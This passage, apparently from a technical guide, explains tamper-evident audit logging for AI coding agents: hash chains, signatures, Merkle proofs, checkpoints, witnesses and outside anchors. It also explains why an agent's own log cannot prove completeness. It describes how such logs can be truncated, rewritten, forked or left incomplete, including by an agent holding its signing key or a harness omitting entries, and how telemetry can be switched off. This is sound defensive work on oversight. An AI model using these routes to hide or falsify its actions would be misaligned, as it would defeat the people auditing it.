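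Ma and Tsudik reduce the problem by protecting the log with two tags based on different initial keys. An auditor receives only one key, which is enough to check the log. An auditor who alters the log can't produce the second tag, so the trusted server will detect the change. The server can still forge everything. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography to separate writing a log from verifying it, so a reader can check entries without being able to create them.

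### Cutting off the end

Truncation is a natural choice for an intruder, since the entries that reveal a break-in are usually the most recent. It is also hard to detect, because if someone deletes events 6 to 8, the first five hashes and tags are still correct.

Schneier and Kelsey expect the trusted machine to detect missing entries the next time the two machines communicate. Ma and Tsudik object that it can't do this without the expected number of entries. The objection holds while a log is still open, because a shortened log looks just like one from an idle machine. One remedy is to write an entry at a fixed rate even when nothing happens. Ma and Tsudik consider this a waste of resources, but their concern is partly with small devices such as medical implants. For a coding agent, one short entry a minute would use almost no resources. An intruder who had cut off event 6 couldn't continue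 the series without k₆, so the gap would show within about a minute. A crash would leave the same gap, so somebody has to investigate every one.

A closing record helps reveal whether someone has shortened a finished log. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the machine writes a final entry and then erases the last key. Anyone who shortens the log afterwards also removes the final entry, and can't create a valid replacement from the machine because its key has been erased. The design also protects the beginning of the log. The trusted machine receives the first key before regular logging starts, which leaves evidence outside the logging machine that a log should exist. If the trusted machine's reply doesn't arrive in time, the logging machine records the failure and closes the log. Without this protection, an intruder could delete the entire log and claim that it had never started.

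Sharif's closing record contains a session hash, computed from all the earlier hashes in order, and should also contain the number of records. Without a signature, this offers no protection, since an intruder can delete events 6 to 8 and write a new closing record with a lower count and a matching session hash. The draft does recommend storing the session hash in a separate append-only system.

The draft's handling of crashes creates another opening for tampering. If an agent stops without writing a closing record, monitoring systems are supposed to detect this and add a synthetic one, marked as crash recovery. An intruder could delete everything after event 5 in the "billing" ledger and kill the agent's process. The monitoring system would then add a closing record, making the five-event ledger look complete. Readers should therefore treat a synthetic closing record as a sign that how the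 session ended is unknown.

In Ma and Tsudik's own solution, the machine combines each new tag with the earlier ones into a single aggregate tag and erases the individual tags. After event 6, one tag covers all six entries. An intruder who wants to delete event 6 unnoticed needs the aggregate tag for events 1 to 5, which the machine no longer has and nobody can compute without the old keys. However, a reader who wants to verify only event 5 must check the whole log. Keeping the individual tags as well would solve this, but in the basic scheme anyone could then combine the first five into a valid aggregate, so the designers needed an extension to prevent that. A backup made just after event 5 creates a similar risk, because it contains the aggregate tag the intruder needs.

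Most coding agents can use a simpler method and send each entry to the trusted machine at once. Schneier and Kelsey recommend this for any machine with a fast, reliable and constant connection, which a coding agent in a cloud container normally has. They designed their own method for devices that are often offline, such as electronic wallets. If an intruder arrives after event 6, the first six entries are already out of reach on the trusted machine. Changing keys are still useful for entries that wait on the agent's machine during a network failure, including one that the intruder causes.

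### Signatures and who holds the key

Digital signatures avoid the shared-key problem. If the company's logging service signs the "billing" ledger, the customer can verify it with the public key alone. The company also can't easily disown the ledger later, unless it can claim that someone stole the key.

What a signature covers matters as much as who made it. A signature on r₅ alone protects the text of event 5 but not its position, so somebody could delete event 6 and leave seven records with valid signatures. A signature on h₅ covers events 1 to 5 in order. Sharif's draft achieves nearly the same by signing the whole record, including the hash of the previous record.

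None of this helps if the agent can use the signing key, because it can then edit event 5, recompute the hashes and sign all the results again. Sharif's draft is inconsistent about whose key should sign the records. In the basic procedure, the agent signs them with its private key, and the draft recommends using the same key that serves as the agent's identity. For deployments with verified agent identities, it recommends that an independent component write the records and sign them with its own key. The second arrangement is much better, because an agent's signature can show that a request came from that agent but gives almost no protection to the agent's own log.

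The IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another draft, requires this separation. The platform that operates the log signs the entries with a key the agent does not control. This stops the agent from forging its own trail, but the platform's operator could still forge it.

A signing service that holds the key on another machine must check each entry before signing it. Otherwise, an agent that can't read the key could still send the service an altered event 5 and get a new signature. The service must store the number and hash of the last entry it signed and sign only an entry that directly follows it, so that it never signs a second version of an old one. A false entry that arrives in the right order will still get a valid signature.

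| Where the key is | Who could sign a rewritten ledger |
|---|---|
| A file in the workspace | The agent, Dana, an administrator or an intruder |
| The harness, under a separate account | An administrator, or an intruder who gains full control of the machine |
| A separate signing service that keeps count | Whoever runs the service, or an intruder who takes it over |
| A service run by another company | That company, or someone who colludes with it |

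Signatures also protect a record only from the moment of signing. Nian and colleagues point out that signing a log later can't certify that nobody changed it before then. If the company signs its ledgers every evening at 18:00 and an administrator edits event 5 at 15:00, the signature will cover the altered version. Signing each entry as it arrives leaves only moments for such an edit.

If a thief obtains a long-lived signing key in October, the signatures from September become doubtful too, because the thief can sign new entries with September dates. Signatures can have forward integrity, just as MACs can. In the publicly verifiable version of Ma and Tsudik's scheme, the private key changes over time and the old keys are deleted, so a thief can't sign entries for an earlier period.

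### Is a signed log always stronger?

Nian and colleagues rank logs on a four-level scale: unprotected, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The scale is a convenient summary, but a higher level doesn't always mean better protection. The table below shows six arrangements for the "billing" ledger. The attacker in the last two columns controls the build machine and knows how to recompute hashes.

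| Arrangement | Level on the scale | Attacker edits event 5 | Attacker deletes event 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once disc, no hashes | Append-only | Impossible | Impossible |
| Hash chain, kept only on the build machine | Hash-chained | Undetected | Undetected |
| Hash chain, with h₈ also held by the customer | Hash-chained | Detected | Detected |
| Entries signed one by one without a chain, key elsewhere | Signed | Detected | Undetected |
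| Signed chain, key on the build machine | Signed | Undetected | Undetected |
| Signed chain, key in a separate service that keeps count | Signed | Detected | Detected |

A hash chain whose latest hash is held by the customer is stronger than a signed chain whose key is on the attacker's machine, although the scale ranks it one level lower. Entries signed one by one also reach the top level, because the definition requires only signed "entries or batches", yet they can protect less well against deletion than a chain does. Even when a signing service signs the entries, an attacker can still truncate the copy on the build machine. To detect this, a reader would have to get the count of signed entries from the signing service.

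The append-only level describes prevention, while the two levels above it describe detection, so the three don't belong on a single scale. A write-once disc can still contain the original event 5 after an attack. The customer's copy of h₈ would prove that the company's ledger had changed, but nobody could recover the old text from it.

Nian and colleagues do describe the top level as allowing outsiders to verify the log "without relying on the original system". Read strictly, that would disqualify a log whose key is on the original system. But they don't apply this test to their own example, the tool-call firewall AEGIS. They place it at the top level because its records are signed and hash-chained, and their summary card for it lists the algorithms but not who holds the key.

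This matters because their formal definition of an auditable system includes a minimum level of integrity. An organisation that demanded the top level from its suppliers would accept the fifth arrangement in the table and reject the third.

It would do better to ask each supplier who can use the signing key, how soon the signature follows an event, whether the signature covers the order of the entries, and who else holds a recent hash. For the "billing" ledger, a good answer could be: "A separate service signs the latest hash within a second of each entry. The build machine can't use the key or have an old entry signed again. The customer receives the entry count and the latest hash every hour."

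## Proof held by someone else: Merkle trees, checkpoints and witnesses

Once a customer holds the entry count and latest hash of the "billing" ledger, the company can't rewrite the entries they cover without risking detection. If the company signs these two values as a checkpoint, the signature protects both sides, because the customer can't invent a different hash later and accuse the company of tampering.

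Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, treat the logger, the party that runs the log, as completely untrusted, because it writes every entry and makes every signature. Clients create events, and the logger stores them and issues a signed checkpoint after each one. Auditors collect the checkpoints and demand proof that they agree with one another. At least one auditor must be honest, and clients must pass each checkpoint to auditors immediately, so that a client can't later help the logger remove the event. In the invented "billing" case, the harness is the client, the company's logging service is the logger and the customer is an auditor.

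If a company knows that nobody will ever check a checkpoint, it can freely alter the log entries that only that checkpoint protects. A checkpoint stored in the company's own database therefore gives an outsider little assurance. A checkpoint in the customer's mailbox is useful even if the customer opens it only when a dispute begins, because the company can't count on it staying unread.

### Building a tree over the eight events

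Proving to an outsider that a hash chain contains an event can take a lot of data. To prove to someone holding h₈ that event 6 is in the ledger, the company has to supply h₅ and the full records of events 6, 7 and 8, because each hash depends on the one before. Crosby and Wallach calculate that the proof for a random event in a log of 80 million would contain 40 million hashes on average.

A Merkle tree makes this proof much shorter. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines the tree exactly for public logs of the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. The same definition can be applied to a simplified "billing" ledger with eight records, r₁ to r₈, one per event. Each record gets a leaf hash, Lᵢ = H(0x00 ‖ rᵢ). Each pair of neighbouring hashes gets a parent hash, H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right), and the pairing repeats until one hash,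 the root, remains.

```
                       root
                 /             \
            N1-4                 N5-8
           /    \               /    \
       N1-2      N3-4       N5-6      N7-8
       /  \      /  \       /  \      /  \
      L1   L2   L3   L4    L5   L6   L7   L8
```

The single bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish leaves from parents. Without them, someone could present the 64 bytes formed by L5 and L6 as a record in the ledger, and the proof for this false record would pass verification.

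Suppose the customer has a checkpoint with the root for eight entries, and the company now discloses the record of event 6. To prove that the record is in the tree, the company adds three hashes: L5 (event 5), N7-8 (events 7 and 8) and N1-4 (events 1 to 4). The customer then computes:

1. L6 = H(0x00 ‖ r₆)
2. N5-6 = H(0x01 ‖ L5 ‖ L6)
3. N5-8 = H(0x01 ‖ N5-6 ‖ N7-8)
4. root = H(0x01 ‖ N1-4 ‖ N5-8)

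If the result matches the root in the checkpoint, the ledger contained exactly this record in sixth place when the company signed. If the company had since changed "db-prod" to "db-staging" in the record, L6 and every hash above it would be different. The company could not feasibly find three other hashes that still lead to the old root.

This *inclusion proof* takes 96 bytes. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach's prototype, which used a similar tree, produced complete proofs of about 3,100 bytes for 80 million events. It could add 1,750 events per second on one processor core, far more than a coding agent generates.

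For a ledger of a few thousand entries, confidentiality may matter more than size. The customer sees the record of event 6 but only hashes of the other seven. A hash protects short, predictable records poorly, so each record should include a random value.

The tree also works when the number of entries isn't a power of two. In Certificate Transparency, the left side of the tree holds the largest power of two smaller than the total number of entries. Seven entries split into four and three, and the three split into two and one. The Flight Recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues instead repeats the last leaf until the tree is full, so a ledger of seven entries has the same root as a ledger of eight in which the seventh appears twice. The sequence number in each record would expose the repetition, and a checkpoint that states the number of entries removes the ambiguity.

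An inclusion proof helps only with an entry that the customer already knows about. Crosby and Wallach also describe a way to prove that a list of matching entries is complete. Suppose the harness flags every entry that involves a production system. Each parent in the tree is flagged if either of its children is, and the hashes cover the flags. When the customer asks for all flagged entries, the company returns them, along with one hash for each part of the tree that has no flags. If the company leaves out a flagged entry, the customer can see a mismatch. But the list is complete only if the harness set the flags correctly when it wrote the entries. If it set them from the label "staging" instead of the actual connection, the list would omit event 6 and still pass every check.

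### Proving that a longer log extends a shorter one

A customer with two checkpoints also needs to know whether the later ledger still contains everything in the earlier one. A *consistency proof* lets them check this without seeing any records.

Suppose the customer received one checkpoint at 11:00, when the ledger had seven entries, and another at 14:00, when it had eight. The company sends L7, L8, N5-6 and N1-4, and the customer uses them to compute both roots:

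```
root for 7 = H(0x01 ‖ N1-4 ‖ H(0x01 ‖ N5-6 ‖ L7))
root for 8 = H(0x01 ‖ N1-4 ‖ H(0x01 ‖ N5-6 ‖ H(0x01 ‖ L7 ‖ L8)))
```

Both results must match the signed checkpoints. Since both lines use the same hashes for events 1 to 7, the first seven entries must be identical in the two ledgers. If somebody had deleted event 6 at noon, no set of four hashes would produce both roots. According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof for a log of n entries needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, or 21 for a million entries. After a successful check, the customer can discard the earlier checkpoint.

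With a hash chain, the auditor would need every record between the two checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach consider this feasible only for small logs or for auditors who receive every event anyway. A single agent's ledger may well be small enough. A team whose customer is allowed to read all the records could therefore keep a plain hash chain and give that customer signed copies of the latest hash.

The customer's software should check the consistency proof for every checkpoint, because the proofs take so little computation. Crosby and Wallach point out that a logger that tampers regularly has almost no chance of escaping even if auditors check only a random selection. Suppose the customer tests one checkpoint in ten, and each act of tampering would show up in only one checkpoint. A company that tampered 50 times would escape with a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But somebody who wants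 to hide event 6 has to tamper only once, and would escape nine times out of ten.

### Split views and witnesses

The company could keep two different ledgers and produce valid proofs for both. Suppose it shows the customer a ledger in which the migration reached staging, and shows its insurer one in which the migration reached production. Each ledger has its own tree, signed checkpoints and valid proofs, so neither reader can find a fault alone. This is a *split view*, also called equivocation or a fork. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a split view can defeat the checks in their specification. They conclude that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party, and leave the remedies to other work.

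The customer and the insurer could expose the split by comparing checkpoints. If both checkpoints cover eight entries but contain different roots, the two signatures prove that the company signed two histories. If one covers seven entries and the other eight, the customer and the insurer can demand a consistency proof, which the company can't produce. Crosby and Wallach suggest that clients and auditors pass checkpoints to one another, or that the logger publish them where everyone will see the same ones. The first method works only if the readers are in contact, and this customer may not know that the insurer exists.

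Witnesses solve that problem by checking a log on behalf of readers who never meet. A witness typically works in four steps:

1. It keeps the last checkpoint that it countersigned.
2. The log's operator sends a new checkpoint and a consistency proof from the old one.
3. The witness checks the operator's signature and the proof.
4. If both are valid, it countersigns the new checkpoint and stores it in place of the old one. If the signature is valid but the proof fails, it refuses and keeps the new checkpoint as evidence.

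Readers then accept only checkpoints with enough countersignatures. If there are three witnesses and one countersignature is enough, the company can send different histories to two honest witnesses, and both will sign. If readers require two of the three, any two accepted checkpoints share at least one witness. An honest witness signs only one history, so a split view would need at least one dishonest witness. In general, readers should require countersignatures from more than half of the witnesses.

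Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a public log of this kind for the Go programming language. The log stores fingerprints of published code packages, and independent parties continuously check that its existing entries don't change. Somebody also has to read the new entries. A witness receives only hashes, so it would countersign a ledger even if event 6 openly named the production database.

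### Using a public log: Rekor and SCITT

A company can publish its ledger's checkpoints in an existing public transparency log instead of recruiting witnesses itself. The log then contains a hash of each checkpoint, while the ledger stays private.

Rekor is the transparency log of Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned version that is cheaper to run and a plan to move users to it. In a later, undated post, however, Sigstore says its public service will keep version 1 as the default "for the foreseeable future". Version 2 requires changes to client software, and the move to signatures that can withstand quantum computers will require more. Version 2 is available in production for anyone who opts in. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes one project, AICR, that uses it by default.

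Unlike the earlier version, version 2 collects uploads into batches, so a response takes a few seconds. It also no longer returns a signed time, so a ledger has to get one from a separate timestamping service. According to the release post, built-in witnessing was to come "soon". Before relying on the public log for protection against split views, a team should check whether independent witnesses now countersign it.

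Public logs also have outages and limited lifetimes. Sigstore's availability target for version 1 is 99.5%, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year. The ledger software must therefore be able to queue checkpoints and send them later. Sigstore periodically replaces the version 2 log and freezes the old one. It advises users to save the signed item together with the inclusion proof they receive when they upload an entry.

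A retired log can be hard to preserve. The Certificate Transparency log Tuscolo2025h2 stopped accepting entries in January 2026. *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026) reported that the log exceeded the Internet Archive's limit of 1,100 gigabytes for one item. The operators distributed it as a torrent file and asked for suggestions on where to keep it long term. A company that had saved its own proofs and the log's signed checkpoints wouldn't need an archived copy of the log to verify an old entry.

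SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is the IETF's effort to generalise such logs. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works, and the IETF published it on its standards track in June 2026. Someone signs a statement about a piece of software and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and whether the statement meets its published admission rules, then adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline.

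The examples of statements include release approvals and deployment records, so events 5 and 6 would fit with little adaptation. If a record is too sensitive to submit, the company can submit a signed statement containing only the record's hash.

The architecture requires every reader of the log to see the same sequence of statements, but it lets each service choose how to achieve this. Possible methods include trusted hardware, consensus among several machines and cryptographic evidence. Receipts must support inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional. A buyer should therefore ask any service that claims to follow SCITT how it prevents split views. The standard API for such services was also still unfinished in May 2026, when Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud (2026) published a new draft of *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs*.

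### Where to keep a checkpoint

A public log is one kind of *anchor*, a place outside the ledger that holds its checkpoints. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared anchors and rated the cost per event as negligible for signed digests, low for transparency logs and timestamping authorities, and medium for public blockchains. The table below draws on their analysis and adds write-once storage and exchanges between organisations.

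| Anchor | Whom the reader must trust | What it can prove | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Whoever controls the device, and its maker | The stored checkpoint is the original one | Storage and safekeeping | Someone replaces or destroys the device, or bypasses a write-once rule that exists only in software |
| Cloud digest files | The cloud provider | The provider's log files match the digests it signed | Negligible | The provider is a party to the dispute, or its log doesn't cover the action |
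| Timestamping authority | The authority's clock and signing key | A given root existed by a given time | Low | The company gets stamps for two ledgers and shows only one |
| Transparency log with witnesses | A sufficient share of the witnesses | The checkpoint was in a log that all readers see alike | Low, plus a delay of seconds | Too few witnesses, an outage, or a retired log without an archive |
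| Another organisation | That organisation | The ledger still matches what the organisation received | Staff time | It loses the checkpoint, never compares it or colludes with the company |
| Public blockchain | The network as a whole | A given account published the root by a given time | Medium, and fees vary | An outage, a late entry, or a second account with another history |

Crosby and Wallach object to write-once storage because its security depends on the device working correctly. Some products also use ordinary hard disks and enforce the write-once rule in software, which doesn't stop an insider who can remove the disks.

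Cloud digest files suit teams that already keep a provider's activity log. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, issues signed digests of its log files and links each digest to the one before. A team could use these digests to check whether an administrator at the company had altered the log. But CloudTrail logs activity in a cloud account, so it would normally not include Dana's click at event 5.

A timestamping authority signs a hash together with the current time. A timestamp from 11:00 would refute a claim that the company wrote the ledger the night before a meeting with the customer. But the company could still have two versions stamped at 11:00 and wait to see which one it needed. Publishing the hash in a newspaper, which Crosby and Wallach mention as a way to fix a log's state at a known time, makes that harder because every reader sees the same issue.

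For Dana's company and one customer, emailing a signed checkpoint every hour is probably enough, because the customer has good reason to keep the checkpoints and wouldn't gain from helping the company rewrite the ledger. If the customer might need to convince a court or an insurer, a timestamp on each checkpoint would add independent evidence of its date. Witnesses become worthwhile when many customers rely on one ledger and can't easily compare the checkpoints they receive.

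With a public blockchain, anyone can read the published roots, and no single company can remove them. But readers still need to know which blockchain account belongs to the ledger. In the Flight Recorder, the operator has to announce its contract address and account separately, for instance in a signed notice. If two roots are published for the same position under one account, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. This rule doesn't cover a company that publishes different histories under two accounts and announces only the convenient one after a dispute begins. The parties therefore have to agree on the account and record it before any dispute.

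An anchor does not preserve the ledger itself. If the company loses the records and nobody has a copy, a root on a blockchain proves only that some ledger existed.

### Testing the layers

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much protection each part of the Flight Recorder adds. They compared five configurations, each building on the last: a plain JSON log, a fixed schema with a canonical encoding, a hash chain, Merkle trees over batches of 100 events, and roots published on a blockchain.

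They then attacked a simulated log of 10,000 events in four ways: editing an entry, deleting one, swapping the order of entries, and creating a fork, where a second recorder continued the log with a different history. They tried each attack at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the very end. The timings in the table are medians from 30 runs.

| Configuration | Edits detected | Deletions detected | Reorderings detected | Forks detected | Time per event | Storage per event |
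|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes |
| With schema | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 µs | 476 bytes |
| With hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes |
| With Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes |
| With blockchain anchor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes |

No configuration raised a false alarm. With the chain alone, the check missed an edit or deletion of the final event because no later hash covered it. Adding the Merkle tree let the check detect both changes, since the tree had stored a hash of every event in the batch, including the last.

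The 100% result for Merkle trees depends on an attacker who changes an event but leaves the old tree alone. An attacker who controls the machine could also recompute the leaf, the hashes above it and the roots of all later batches. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't describe a test of this attack, but their fork results suggest that the check would miss it. A forked log has its own valid chain and trees, and without an outside anchor the check detected none of the ten forks. A rebuilt log would be just as consistent internally. Against an attacker who can rebuild the log, then, the Merkle tree makes proofs shorter but adds no protection until somebody else holds the root, and the hash chain's 90% result has the same limitation.

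The test also overstates how well the tree protects the last event, because 10,000 is a multiple of 100 and every event therefore belonged to a finished batch. In a running ledger, up to 99 of the latest entries may not be in any tree yet, and the last one would then be as exposed as it was with the chain alone.

The blockchain, the only outside anchor in the experiment, exposed the forks because their roots differed from the published ones. A customer who had received the same roots by email could have made the same comparison. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test signed digests or timestamping authorities and leave that to future work. The experiment supports keeping roots outside the company, but it doesn't show that a blockchain detects more than the alternatives.

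The full system adds little overhead, about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event compared with the plain JSON log. The paper's abstract describes it as adding about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but in the detailed results these are totals. Every hundredth event takes much longer because it closes a batch, and the software then has to build the tree and sign a blockchain transaction. This brings the 99th percentile to about 30 milliseconds. The timing excludes sending the transaction over the network, which the software could do in the background. In a smaller test with 38 events from real coding-agent runs, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event.

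### How often to issue a checkpoint

A checkpoint protects only the entries that existed when an outside party received it. An attacker can rewrite later entries unseen, so the interval between checkpoints sets the longest period of the record that is exposed.

Suppose the customer receives a checkpoint every hour. The one at 10:00 covers events 1 to 4. Dana approves the staging run at 10:03, and the migration reaches production at 10:05. At 10:30, an administrator who also controls the signing key changes "staging" to "production" throughout event 5 and recomputes the later hashes. The 11:00 checkpoint covers the altered version. The consistency proof from 10:00 to 11:00 is valid because the first four entries haven't changed. If the administrator had waited until 11:01, the new ledger would have contradicted the 11:00 checkpoint in the customer's mailbox.

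Shorter intervals cost more if each checkpoint carries a fee. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the processing fees for 100 transactions on a blockchain test network and projected the cost of anchoring 100,000 events, assuming one event per second. They compared Ethereum with a layer-2 network, which handles transactions more cheaply and settles them on Ethereum.

| Events per batch | Period open to rewriting | Cost on layer 2 | Cost on Ethereum |
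|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | $4.59 | $13,770 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $0.23 | $688.50 |

These figures are projections based on assumed fees and an Ether price of $2,500. Even if real fees were several times higher, most companies could still afford layer 2, while Ethereum itself would be hard to justify for this purpose.

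The assumption of one event per second matters more. In the "billing" case, the agent created its workspace at 09:02, and the ledger reached its 68th entry at about 10:06. At that rate, a batch of 100 would close at around 10:35. The company could rewrite the whole record of the approval and the migration for half an hour after the damage, whereas the table gives 100 seconds for the same batch size. A ledger for an agent that works in bursts should therefore issue checkpoints at fixed time intervals, or before and after important actions, instead of waiting for a full batch.

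For event 6, the harness could write entry e-067 with the proposed command, the policy check and the approval it relied on, then start the migration only after an outside party has confirmed a checkpoint that covers the entry. A second checkpoint would follow entry e-068, which records the result. This would add perhaps a few seconds to a 45-second action, and nobody could later rewrite Dana's approval to fit the outcome. The same delay before every file edit would be a nuisance with little benefit.

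The team must also decide what happens when the anchor is unavailable. In the Flight Recorder, the agent continues without anchoring, and the period whose entries could be rewritten grows until the connection returns. Continuing is reasonable for tests and edits in a workspace. A production migration can usually wait, and if it can't, the ledger should record who decided to go ahead.

An operator could also delay a checkpoint to gain time for a rewrite. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that detecting this requires somebody to watch for regular anchors. A fixed schedule makes this easier, with a checkpoint every hour even if the ledger has no new entries. If the 11:00 checkpoint hasn't arrived by 11:05, the customer should ask for it at once, because until it arrives the operator can still change anything it recorded after 10:00.

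## Whether anything is missing: who writes the record and what a second record adds

Suppose the harness in the invented "billing" case never writes entries e-067 and e-068, so the ledger contains nothing about event 6. The next action gets the number e-067, each hash follows correctly from the one before, and the customer's 11:00 checkpoint matches. All hash and signature checks pass because they test only entries that exist.

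A ledger needs three separate properties. *Integrity* means the entries haven't changed since the harness wrote them. *Completeness* means every event that belongs in the ledger has an entry. *Truth* means the entries match what happened.

| What the ledger contains about event 6 | Integrity | Completeness | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct entry that somebody later changed from "db-prod" to "db-staging" | No | Yes | No |
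| No entry, with all other entries correct and unchanged | Yes | No | Yes |
| An entry with "db-staging", exactly as the harness wrote it | Yes | Yes | No |

Hashes and signatures can detect a problem only in the first row.

A financial auditing standard that Zhao and colleagues cite makes a similar distinction between *occurrence* (the recorded events happened) and *completeness* (the books contain every event). To test completeness, an auditor starts from an outside source, such as a supplier's confirmation, and looks for the matching entry in the company's books.

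### Two histories with the same log

Zhao and colleagues prove that examining an agent's own log can't replace such an outside source. In their model, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. This party writes and signs its own log, and may leave actions out but never invents any. An independent writer, such as a gateway controlled by another team, accurately records everything that passes through it, and the audited party can't alter those records. A rule for judging claims is *sound* if it returns "supported" only for true claims and "contradicted" only for false ones.

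In the "billing" case, the claim could be that every production migration by the agent on 14 September had a prior grant specifying production. The argument then has five steps:

1. In one possible history, the agent never touches production. The harness records the other seven events, and the claim is true.
2. In another, the agent runs the migration on production without a grant, and the harness leaves event 6 out. The claim is false.
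3. Both histories produce exactly the same log, with the same hashes, signatures and checkpoints.
4. A rule that reads only this log has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer.
5. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. A sound rule can therefore answer only "undecidable".

The proof applies to any way of reading the log, so a more experienced investigator or a better model would face the same limit. Checkpoints held by the customer don't help, because they cover only the entries that the harness submitted. Sequence numbers don't help either if the harness assigns them, since it can number only the entries it keeps.

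To support the claim, an auditor needs records that would have revealed any violation, including one that nobody suspects. Contradicting it takes less evidence, because one production migration without a grant is enough if the log of grants is complete.

Zhao and colleagues present a second record as necessary but not sufficient. If the agent can bypass the gateway, two different histories can still produce identical evidence, even with the gateway's log included. Their model also understates what the audited party can do, because a real harness can write false entries as well as leave out true ones.

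### Where a second record can come from

An outside record has to come from a component that the agent's actions pass through or change. The table below compares the main candidates.

| Recording point | What it could show about event 6 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness hooks and telemetry | The proposed command, the policy check, Dana's answer and the output sent to the model | Anything the harness drops, and most of what the command's own programs do |
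| Operating-system monitoring | Every program that started, the files it changed and its exit code, and possibly its network connections | Why the command ran, who approved it and what changed inside the database |
| Tool or network gateway | The destination, time and login, and the database statements if the gateway can read them | Any action that takes another route |
| Code host | Nothing, because no branch moved | Everything between the creation of the branch and the push |
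| Model provider's stored calls | The tool call the model proposed, and any output the harness sent back | Whether the command really ran, and commands that a person typed |

Only the first of these is part of the harness, so it can't serve as the second writer for the harness's own log. If the harness has captured only a script's name, operating-system monitoring can show the twenty programs that the script starts. But monitoring on the build machine can't show which invoices changed in the production database.

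For event 6, the best outside record would come from a gateway in front of the database, or from the database's own log, because these show where the migration arrived. The model provider's copy is more independent of the company, but it contains tool outputs only as the harness reported them. If the harness sent the model a false report that the migration had reached staging, the provider would store that report.

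### What the coding products can record

Products usually offer several kinds of log, and an organisation may have to switch them on. Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes how Claude Code can export usage metrics, event records and, in beta, traces that connect each prompt to the model requests and tool calls that followed. The export uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for operational data. An organisation receives these data only after someone sets a variable to enable telemetry and chooses a destination, and tracing requires an additional setting.

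By default, Claude Code's traces omit the prompt text and the details and content of tool calls. A default trace of event 6 might show that a shell command ran for 45 seconds but not that it contained `--env staging`. Even if the organisation turns on content recording, a tool call that raises an error produces no output event. The trace can mark the call as failed, but an investigator would need another source for the error message.

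Some of these settings affect whether the record is complete. A settings file in the "billing" repository can't send telemetry to a new destination, but it can switch off one of the three kinds of data unless an administrator or the starting environment has set that option. Developers can do the same in their own settings. Administrators can prevent this by setting the option in the managed settings file. They also need to watch for failures. According to Anthropic, if the receiving server is unreachable or rejects the data, the agent by default continues and drops the telemetry without reporting an error.

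Anthropic also keeps some session records on its own servers. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes consolidated transcripts that organisations can retrieve, with prompts, responses, tool activity and verified user IDs. The beta excludes Claude Code on the web and sessions through the Claude Platform, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. The document lists the content of tool calls to the web and through MCP, a protocol for connecting outside tools. A buyer should ask whether the transcripts would also include the shell command behind event 6.

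Codex has a similar division. Its telemetry includes tool calls and approvals, but Vaughan's developer guide *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry* (2026) notes that the export is off by default. OpenAI's *Governance* describes a separate Compliance API that exports detailed activity logs for audits and investigations. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Governance APIs* (2026), these logs are available for up to 30 days and exclude sessions authenticated with an API key, a secret code that programs use instead of a personal account. An automated build that uses an API key could therefore run Codex without appearing in these logs.

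OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the company closes this gap in its own setup by requiring staff to sign in through ChatGPT and restricting access to its enterprise workspace. Their Codex activity is then available in the compliance logs. An organisation that records only what happens on laptops misses Codex's cloud tasks instead, because those tasks emit no telemetry from a device.

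OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* calls the exported compliance files "immutable". A customer who relies on these files still has to trust that OpenAI wrote the right entries.

For Cursor, a team can use hooks, small programs that run at fixed points in an agent's work, such as before a tool call. SafeDep's *Gryph* is an open-source logger that uses the hooks in Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and other agents. It records file reads and writes, commands and tool calls in a database on the developer's machine. It can also flag access to sensitive files, which could help an investigator find out when the agent read `config/local.env`. But an agent running under Dana's account could normally delete the database, so the team should export the entries to another machine as they arrive.

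With Copilot's cloud agent, Dana can't quietly remove event 6 from the session log, because GitHub keeps the log. But GitHub also runs the agent, so an outsider who wants to check the log needs a record from a source other than GitHub.

### What a log from a laptop can prove

Sending a laptop's events to a central server protects the received copies from later deletion, but the events still come from a machine the user controls. WorkOS's *One audit trail for every coding agent, and what it proves* (2026) describes this limit in the company's own logger for Claude Code, Codex and two other agents.

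The laptop identifies itself with a device certificate. A server checks the certificate, looks up the device's owner and adds the owner's name, organisation and network address to each event, ignoring any identity the laptop supplied. This prevents one employee from sending events under another's name, but Dana can still report an action that never happened or stop the reports.

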